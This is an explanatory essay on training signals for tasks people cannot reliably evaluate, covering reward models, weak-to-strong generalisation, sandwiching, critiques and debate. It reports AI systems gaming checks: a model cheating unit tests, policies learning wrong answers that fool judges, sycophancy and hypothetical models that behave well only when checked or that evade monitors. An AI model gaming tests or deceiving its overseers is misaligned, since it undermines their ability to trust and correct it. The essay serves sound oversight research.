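# Training signals for AI tasks that people cannot evaluate: monitoring and generalisation

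## Why human judgement stops being a reliable training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to give useful and honest answers, using a training signal, which is the set of labels, comparisons or scores that determine how training changes the model. Human judgement has supplied much of this signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train the model. This method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can for short, everyday questions, but often cannot for a long program or an argument that a new AI system is safe. Developers who want to train a model on such work need a better signal than unaided human judgement.

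### From a comparison to a reward

The basic loop comes from Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Its three processes run at the same time. The policy, the model being trained, produces samples of behaviour, and people compare them in pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. With language models, each pair is two answers to the same prompt.

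The reward model gives an answer R to a question Q a single number, W(Q, R). To connect numbers with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write it, the probability that a person prefers R₁ to R₂ is

P(R₁ ≻ R₂ | Q) = σ(W(Q, R₁) − W(Q, R₂)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices that people made. Nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is correct, so the score measures only what tends to win comparisons.

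Developers use a reward model because human evaluation is slow and expensive. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes, according to Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike co-led OpenAI's work on supervising very capable models, and the essay is an early defence of the company's alignment approach.

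*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, the verdict of a person working under a time limit, and the automatic score used in training. The reward model can mispredict people's verdicts, and those verdicts can themselves be wrong. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

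### Rewards that a machine can check

For some tasks, developers can train without human judgement by using a verifiable reward, which comes from a mechanical check. The check might be a unit test, which runs a program on a set input and compares the result with the expected one, or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Chess is the clearest example. Leike (2023) pointed out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a supervisor only has to see who won, and need not understand the winning strategy. The supervisor's skill therefore doesn't limit how good the policy can become.

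A check covers only what somebody built into it. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study averaged 34 unit tests each, while the computer science students recruited as judges averaged 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program could pass the students' tests and fail the full set. Models also try to pass tests without doing the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that had no honest solution.

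Engineers can repair a flawed test, but many tasks offer nothing to test. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a long series of actions. The supervisor wants to know whether those actions would harm someone, but letting the agent proceed to find out could cause that harm.

### Fuzzy tasks, easy and hard

Human judgement can be a reliable training signal even when no mechanical check exists. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, the standard is harder to state and reasonable experts may differ. People still handle many fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could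 write down the rule they apply.

Nobody has a formula for a good paragraph, but readers recognise one reliably enough to provide a training signal. Bowkis and colleagues think this explains why models write well. If people could supervise the writing directly, its quality is weak evidence about how models perform on tasks that people cannot supervise. This answers the common argument that good writing by models trained largely on verifiable tasks shows that skill spreads to fuzzy work in general.

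Human judgement is unreliable on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard for judging the result and on which people's verdicts are "systematically flawed". If a mechanical check exists, it can replace flawed judgement, and if judgement is sound, the lack of a check matters little. Deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a future model meets both conditions, as did some past scientific questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. A model trained on the verdicts of eminent physicists in 1880 would have learned to affirm the aether. Later experiments corrected the physicists, but Bowkis and colleagues stress that a developer judging whether a dangerous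 system is safe may not get a second try.

Disagreement between judges is the more visible sign that human judgement has become unreliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals that a model had written. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences matched in an estimated 53% of cases, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs, counting only judgements held with strong confidence. It rose to 77%, on 92 pairs of proposals, when the comparison was limited to pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched those judgements 60% of the time, so using a model as the judge would not have made the signal reliable.

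Discussion and filtering seem to produce cleaner labels, but partly by discarding the close calls, where developers most need guidance. Agreement is also a weak proxy for truth, since experts can agree on something false, as physicists did in 1880.

The number of tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate is likely to grow. In his 2023 talk, Leike observed that AI attempts harder tasks as it improves, but people do not become able to evaluate harder ones. OpenAI's example of where this could lead is a system that proposes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that developers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. He also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Published test scores are a poor guide to the problem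 because benchmark builders tend to avoid fuzzy tasks, which are hard to grade. *benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that this makes models look more capable than they are, and adds anecdotally that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

### Random slips and consistent mistakes

The damage a wrong label does depends on the pattern of errors it belongs to. Suppose a developer trains a model to write reports on whether an experiment supports a claim. Judges compare 1,000 pairs of reports, each containing one true, cautious report and one false, confident report. They prefer the false report in 100 pairs.

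Suppose first that the judges are careless: they understand the material but occasionally misread a line, with the same 10% risk of error on every pair. Adding judges reduces the errors. If three independent judges vote on each pair, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five judges 0.9%. Even without voting, the reward model scores the true report higher. The true report wins nine times in ten across the whole set, so its fitted score is ahead by ln 9, about 2.2. The errors shrink this lead but don't reverse it, so a policy that maximises the score will write true reports.

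The judges might instead be careful but share a blind spot. In 900 pairs, the false report contains a plain mistake, and all five judges would catch it. In the remaining 100, the mistake is in a statistical step that none of them can follow and the prose is assured, so all five would choose the false report. An auditor who knew the ground truth would record 90% accuracy, the same as for the careless judges, but voting would not help because all five judges make the same errors. The reward model would learn to prefer a confident report with a buried flaw to a true one, and more data of the same kind would reinforce that preference.

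The new policy's error rate can rise above 10%, because those 100 pairs reflect how often the old policy happened to bury a flaw, and nothing holds the new policy to that frequency. If the new policy can bury a flaw in a report on any experiment, the highest-scoring report is false every time. Real training usually stops short of this extreme, because developers penalise a policy for straying too far from its starting point and reward models blur the categories they learn, but it still pushes the policy towards burying flaws.

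Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give this pressure a mathematical form. They study sycophancy, the habit of endorsing whatever the user already believes. To a first approximation, optimisation makes a trait more common when the trait has a positive covariance with the learned reward among the starting policy's answers. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, and that appears with probability p, the covariance is

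p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

The sign of the reward gap determines which way behaviour drifts, though a rare trait spreads slowly at first. For the buried flaw, the gap is positive under the judges with the blind spot and negative under the careless judges. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common in their computational experiments, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement, but a developer can apply it only after working out that agreement is the trait to penalise.

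Real preference data contain biases of this kind. In 2,500 examples from a widely used collection, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and models judging these pairs favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. A mild human bias can become this strong in a model because the model picks whichever answer scores higher, however small the difference. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18, but if all else is equal, the answer with jargon wins every time.

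People shown the rewritten pairs mostly shared the reward models' preference for lists, which may be a matter of taste. But the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. Retraining them on examples that explicitly marked down the biased answers reduced the average rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gain was modest, and the researchers already knew which five biases to look for.

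An observer cannot always tell whether judges' errors are random or systematic. Fatigue, for example, may push tired judges in the same direction rather than just adding random error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in raters' state as another bias that a reward model can learn and training can then amplify.

A capable learner may make matters worse by reproducing its supervisors' errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared synthetic labels with random errors to labels whose errors a strong model could reproduce exactly. They concluded that the structure of the errors matters a great deal, as well as their number. They expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, which would include imitating their blind spots.

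The theory is more settled than the evidence that ordinary RLHF has already taught models to exploit human judges. Wen and colleagues reported that it had. After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups while correctness barely moved, and in one set-up the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence. In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll add that they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human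 feedback creates incentives to mislead the people who give it.

### Two routes to a better signal

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a research team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, to work on AI systems much smarter than people. It named two ways to get a training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and much of the later research follows one or the other.

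Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. For the experiment reports, an assistant might explain to the judges what is wrong with the statistical step they could not follow, or two models might debate the report in front of them. The aim is to correct the labels before training begins.

The other route is generalisation, in which the developer supervises only what people can supervise and tries to understand and control how the model extends that supervision to everything else. The report-writing model might train on experiments with known outcomes, in the hope that its accuracy carries over to those whose outcomes nobody can check. A related approach trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measures whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. This route doesn't improve the labels for the hard task, so its success depends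 on how the model generalises from the easier ones.

OpenAI's announcement was a plan and contained no results. Three years later, Bowkis and colleagues still named these two approaches as the leading candidates for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, but judged that both had serious open problems.

### Evaluating and producing

The case for AI assistance rests on the premise, which Leike has defended since 2022, that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. People can also tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, or compare phones without knowing how to build one. The most useful example for training is software bugs. Finding an error in a large program is hard, but confirming it is fairly easy once somebody names the line and the input that triggers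 the failure. If the premise holds, a person evaluating work with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI that produces it.

Leike extends the argument to research. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, but separate review committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because if committees accept one paper in four, two that chose at random would agree on 62.5% of papers. Two committees can also both accept a paper that is wrong.

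The premise has clear exceptions, and Leike lists several himself:

- Writing one's own signature takes a second, but telling it from a forgery takes an expert.
- Encrypting a picture of a dog is trivial, whereas recognising one in encrypted data is close to impossible.
- Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot see what is in the capsule without laboratory equipment, and the market fills with poor products.
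- A reviewer who may not run a suspicious program, for fear of what it would do, might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw.

The last case is close to what a supervisor of advanced AI would face, as is research that consists of argument alone. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that people evaluate such research essentially by thinking about it, which is a weak check compared with running an experiment.

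Training a policy on human approval puts pressure on it to confuse the people judging its work, whether or not anything in it resembles an intention to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that its remaining errors will concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Leike accepts that work constructed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and mentions that an author can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. Even when a task is easier to judge than to do, it can still be too hard to judge reliably.

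### Looking beyond the finished answer

So far the judge has seen only the finished report, but a supervisor can also use other traces the model leaves. A monitor is a system that reads a model's outputs, its reasoning or its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and flags unwanted behaviour. The monitor is often a language model itself.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If the report-writing model writes there that the statistical step is unsound, but then presents it with confidence, a monitor can catch the falsehood without anyone having to follow the statistics. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether the model internally represents a statement as true.

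Developers can use a monitor to watch a model, or they can feed its verdicts back into training as a reward or penalty. In the second case, the monitor becomes a training signal and has the same weakness as human judges. If it consistently misses one kind of false report, training will favour that kind.

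## Building a test in which the right answers are known

Developers cannot test a training signal directly on tasks that people cannot evaluate, because they have no answer key to check the results against. Researchers instead choose a task whose answers somebody knows, withhold those answers during training, and use them only to grade the trained model. In *Testbed evals*, Clymer compares this to aerospace engineering, where engineers first test a rocket's parts in pressure chambers and wind tunnels because launching the rocket is an expensive way to test it. Such tests are useful only if they resemble real conditions, and every test bed for training signals differs from the real problem in some way.

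### A small model in place of the human

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, uses the design that needs the fewest resources, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They split a dataset in half and trained the small model on the true labels of the first half. It then labelled the second half, with some mistakes. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels and tested it on new questions with known answers. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on true labels and used its score as the ceiling.

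The design reproduces a supervisor that knows less than the model it trains and makes errors from lack of ability rather than carelessness. It works with any two models and any labelled dataset, and experiments are quick to run because they need no human participants. But this also means that it does not reproduce the mistakes people make.

Researchers usually report the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

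PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 available percentage points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. PGR falls below 0 if the student does worse than its supervisor. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is just another trained model and a student may beat it.

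PGR measures how much of a particular model's ability the labels brought out, so it is a poor way to rank different models. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer vision models. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. The weaker student reached 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

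The score also becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a 20-point gap, an error of one point in the student's measured accuracy shifts PGR by 0.05. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling model 80%, the same error shifts it by 0.5, and a student whose true accuracy is 79% could get a PGR anywhere between 0 and 1. Errors of that size are normal. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error from question sampling is about 1.3 points. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), where the gap was about 21 points, an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 gave a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. With a two-point gap, the uncertainty in PGR would have been ±0.45.

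Two students with the same PGR can also make different errors. Suppose a test asks for a true-or-false verdict on 1,000 claims. The supervisor gets 400 wrong and each student gets 300 wrong, so both students have a PGR of 0.5 if the ceiling is 80%. The first student corrected 100 of the supervisor's errors and copied the other 300. The second corrected 250, copied the other 150 and made 150 new ones. If the supervisor's errors are the persuasive kind that human reviewers share, the first student is more worrying, because a reviewer would miss all 300 of its errors. Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong, in order to detect copying. In this example, the rate would be 75% for the first student and 37.5% for the second.

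PGR also leaves out a practical alternative. A developer who has a few trustworthy labels could skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model on those labels directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a second measure, the outperforming ratio, to compare the two approaches. A value below 1 means direct training would have been better.

### Easy questions for training, hard ones for the test

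Another design keeps every training label correct but limits which questions have labels. Researchers divide one dataset by difficulty, train the model on the easy part and test it on the hard part. This imitates a supervisor who labels questions reliably up to some level of difficulty and gives no labels beyond it. It also separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of wrong labels, whereas the small-model design mixes the two.

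The result depends on whether the questions are split by what people find hard or by what models find hard. Chess puzzles on the website Lichess have ratings based on how human players fare against them, so Burns and colleagues could train on easier puzzles and test on those rated 2000 or more. They varied the upper limit for the training puzzles from 800 to 1300. Most of their language datasets had no such ratings, so they defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it reliably, or asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model. Results from a split based on either measure may be weak evidence about questions that are hard for people.

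An average score can also mislead. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on the test set as a whole but did no better on the hard puzzles than the same models without that training. A test of this kind therefore needs a separate score for the hard questions and a comparison with the same model without the training on easy questions.

The design leaves out the supervisor's uncertainty about their own limits. Someone who already knows all the answers decides which questions are easy and which are hard. A real supervisor may not notice when a question is beyond their ability, and would label some hard questions confidently and wrongly, like the judges in the earlier example who could not follow a statistical step.

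### Non-experts supervise while experts hold the answers

In sandwiching, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model whose ability lies between theirs and that of experts, which gives the test its name. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea back to a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. The non-experts get no help from the experts and cannot use anything the experts have written. The experts only mark the result at the end. If the non-experts have failed, the researchers revise the method and try again, aiming to find one that works the first time on a new task.

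Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others concerned a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read it all.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
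|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

If the unassisted participants count as the weak supervisor and the experts as the ceiling, the equivalent of PGR is about 0.55 for the exams and 0.63 for the stories. These figures are based on four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five, but one person in each group scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%) and beat the model. They excluded both because the design requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that these exclusions made it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help.

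The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Without that feedback, a supervisor of an ungradable task would have to decide when to trust the method, and the participants' confidence was a poor guide. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

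People also often cannot fully state what they want, a difficulty that multiple-choice questions avoid. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more open task, in which people without software expertise guide a model that writes the requirements for a program. It measures success by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve.

Sandwiching captures real human misjudgement, including the tendency to accept a false claim that sounds plausible. Its main weakness is treating the experts' verdict as the truth. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may therefore overlook. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An expert who checks only the reasoning could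 miss this.

Human participants also make the experiments slow. Bowman's *Artificial sandwiching* (2022) discusses using a small model as the non-expert, which makes the design similar to the weak-to-strong one. A commenter objected that this can leave out the problem of conveying to the AI what a person wants, and suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and checking whether the large model ends up carrying it out.

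### Research questions that have since been settled

Sandwiching could not have exposed the error about the aether, because the experts of 1880 would have marked the wrong answer as correct. For cases like this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems solved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Evaluators can then check the model's answer against a solution that was not in its training data.

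*ForeSci* (2026) builds tests of this kind from AI research. Each task gives the model a question, a cutoff date and a packet of evidence from before that date, while later evidence stays hidden for marking. The underlying papers cover four fields and run from January 2023 to March 2026. The builders revise a task if the question is too vague or if the later evidence doesn't match the judgement the task requires.

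Of the four designs, this design comes closest to hard research judgement, since a whole field may have been wrong when the question was open. But the test can include only questions that have since been settled, and these are probably easier to settle than the ones that worry developers most. Published findings can also be wrong. Each new model leaves fewer questions to use, because its training data extend to a later date. Bowkis and colleagues propose using older models with earlier cutoffs, which provides more results to test on, but these models are weaker.

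### Where the small-model test departs from the real problem

Much of the evidence on generalisation depends on the small-model design because it is convenient. The results may be too optimistic, in part because large models are bad at copying the mistakes of small ones. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Human errors may be much easier for models to copy, since they learn to predict human writing.

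They tested an extreme version of this worry by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's verdict, so that the student could repeat it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. A human supervisor's verdicts would be harder to copy, but the drop shows that good results can depend heavily on the student being unable to imitate its supervisor.

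A second difference is that the student's training text probably contained questions much like those in the test, along with correct answers, so the weak labels may only need to draw out things it has seen people write. Superhuman knowledge might come from reinforcement learning or from patterns that no person has described, and could be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because the newer vision models had learned from images without any labels and still outperformed their supervisor.

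The third difference, which affects all four designs, is that somebody can check the answers in every test bed, and a future model may recognise this. Such a model could answer truthfully only when a check was possible, and its test results would still look excellent. Clymer raises the similar case of a system that waits for an opportunity to do harm outside the laboratory. The plan in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* assumes that pretrained models will not have long-term goals and so will not deceive their developers in this way, but none of the paper's experiments test this assumption.

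### What a good test bed needs

A test bed first needs a supervisor that does better than guessing, and a wide gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a test bed for AI agents to search for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. They chose models of 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters because the pair met both requirements and each training run took less than two hours.

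The labels should also be balanced. If 80% of the answers in a dataset are "false", a model that always says "false" scores 80%. Balance across the whole dataset isn't enough if wrong solutions are more common among hard programming problems, because a model could then guess from the problem's difficulty without checking the solution. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty.

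Their agents found other shortcuts. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On the programming data, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. These shortcuts don't need the weak supervisor's labels or the strong model's understanding, yet methods that used them also scored well on the separate, harder questions meant to expose them. A harder test drawn from similar material can share the flaws of the training data, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend a final test on entire datasets that played no part in developing a method. They ran this kind of test on two methods developed on chat data. One worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other failed on programming.

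Access to the scores also needs limits. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some changed a single answer and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the hidden label. Human researchers can also let the true labels influence a method without intending to cheat. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using the true labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR on language tasks by about 10 percentage points compared with using only the weak labels. Burns and colleagues described this as a form of cheating, and they held back GPT-4 and about half of their language datasets while developing their methods.

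A test on unseen datasets needs a second ceiling, a strong model trained on true labels from the original data, because a model may do worse on new material even if its training labels were perfect. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares four ways of training reward models on weak labels. On unfamiliar kinds of preference data, they fell between 5.45 and 8.05 points short of a strong model trained on true labels for that data. The second ceiling also fell about 5.2 points short, so most of the loss came from the change of data, and the weak labels added between 0.23 and 2.83 points.

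## Using AI assistance to help people evaluate outputs

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching test had to work out for themselves how to question their chat assistant. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to structure this assistance so that a person who cannot tell whether a whole report is right only has to answer a narrower question. The main proposals are critiques, recursive reward modelling, debate and decomposition.

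### Critiques

A critique is a second model's account of what is wrong with an output. In the earlier example, one report had a mistake in a statistical step that none of the judges could follow. A critic model might write that the analysis treats 40 measurements from eight patients as if they came from 40 patients. The judges can then check that step instead of searching the whole report for mistakes. They decide whether the objection is right and how much it matters, then choose between the two reports as before, and their choice becomes the training label.

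An AI critic helps people evaluate outputs if they can confirm a flaw much more easily than they can find it, and if the critic raises the flaws that matter. People get no help with an error the critic misses, and a false report of an error may make their label less accurate.

The critic needs its own training signal. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described how his team at OpenAI produced one for code. People inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, so the team knew which flaws the critic should find. The trained critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, although the test bugs were of the same kind as the training bugs. The team then asked people to tell working programs from failing ones without running them. Those who had the critic did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Leike concluded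 only that the critic might have helped.

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. In another experiment from the talk, one model learned to write correct solutions to primary-school mathematics problems that would convince a small verifier model. A second learned to write wrong solutions that would convince the verifier, which learned to tell the two kinds apart. Over successive rounds of training, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions more accurately and quickly. When the team instead trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. However, the model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it was capable of solving. The method also used known answers during training, so it helps with work that people cannot grade only if the model makes that work easy to check too.

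### Recursive reward modelling

Sometimes people cannot judge the critique either. The critic might object that the data violate an assumption of the statistical method, and the judges might not know whether they do. In recursive reward modelling, people also get AI help with judging critiques. They first judge simple help that they can evaluate unaided, such as a check that a quoted figure appears in the source, and developers train an assistant on those judgements. People then use the assistant to judge critiques, and developers train a critic on those judgements. Finally, people use the critic to judge reports.

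A person makes the final judgment at every level. The method assumes that each kind of help is easier to evaluate than the work it supports, and that mistakes at one level don't spread to the next. If the first assistant misses certain errors, the critic can learn to exploit this, and the people judging reports will then rely on flawed critiques.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how a similar chain might perform, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. They had language models of different strengths play four games, with one side acting as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. From these ratings they worked out how skill in each role rises with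 general ability, measured by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
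| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Adding steps to the chain has limited benefit because every step has to succeed. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, that the final model is 500 points above the overseer in general ability, and that it leads by 300 points in the game itself. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives direct oversight a 15% chance of success. One intermediate model raises the chance of success at each step to 43%, but the chance that both steps succeed is only 18%. With two intermediate models, the chance that all three steps succeed is 16%.

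The games are rough stand-ins for real oversight. The hidden flaws in the programs were often obvious to people, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. A judge guessing at random between two sides would be right half the time, so debate's score is also less impressive than it looks. How skill changed with general ability is more informative. In the code game, stronger models improved more at planting flaws than at finding them, mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked. On three of the four question sets used for debate, stronger judges were more accurate and stronger debaters were no harder to judge.

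### Debate

A single critic can invent a flaw and go unchallenged. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which one model defends the report, another attacks it, and the judge decides only which of them won. The rewards are zero-sum. A model that hides or invents a flaw risks having its opponent point this out.

Debate is attractive because the judge has to examine very little. Suppose a report's conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. A full check would take a million judgements at the lowest level. In a debate, the critic picks the claim it considers false, the author supports that claim with ten others, and the critic picks again. After six choices, the judge has a single claim small enough to check. If the conclusion is false and follows logically from the claims beneath it, at least one claim at every level must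 also be false, so an ideal critic can always trace the error to the lowest level.

Real critics may not be able to refute a false argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reported gains on reading comprehension, states that models' skill at refuting must keep pace with their skill at arguing. The best-known threat to this condition is the obfuscated argument, a long case for a false conclusion in which the critic can tell there is a mistake but cannot find it. The debater who made the argument may not know where the mistake is either. The judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection.

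Prover–estimator debate, a protocol from June 2025, is designed to avoid this problem. The critic gives each claim a probability instead of having to name the false one, and the author can challenge any estimate that seems wrong. The protocol works only if small changes in those probabilities would not overturn the conclusion, so it excludes long arguments whose conclusion depends entirely on one delicate step.

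### Training models on debates

In early experiments, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading comprehension, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Later work found a benefit when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

Those studies measured whether a debate helped somebody judge a fixed set of answers. A training signal also has to stay reliable while a policy learns to exploit it, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate could do this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, a player called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, a second player,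 Bob, criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each attempt. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers had the correct answers but used them in training only for a comparison run, where they served as the reward.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers as the reward. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge-only and correct-answer runs. If the gap is measured from the judge's own score on the problems (66.7%), debate recovered 76% of it and the judge alone recovered 56%.

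In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. With debate, her accuracy levelled off and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot see where accuracy peaks and stop training there. Slower learning may partly explain why reward hacking was delayed, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge further, reward hacking began sooner, but adding a third turn in which Alice answered Bob offset this.

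The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. In early runs, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob's shorter critiques pointed to specific mistakes when there were any, but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Some of this is tolerable because developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob after training. But the word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, and a flaw in a long safety argument could easily take more than 150 words to explain.

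No person judged the answers in this experiment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that to be normal, because a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. Human judgement would influence the policy only indirectly, through the judge model and the rules.

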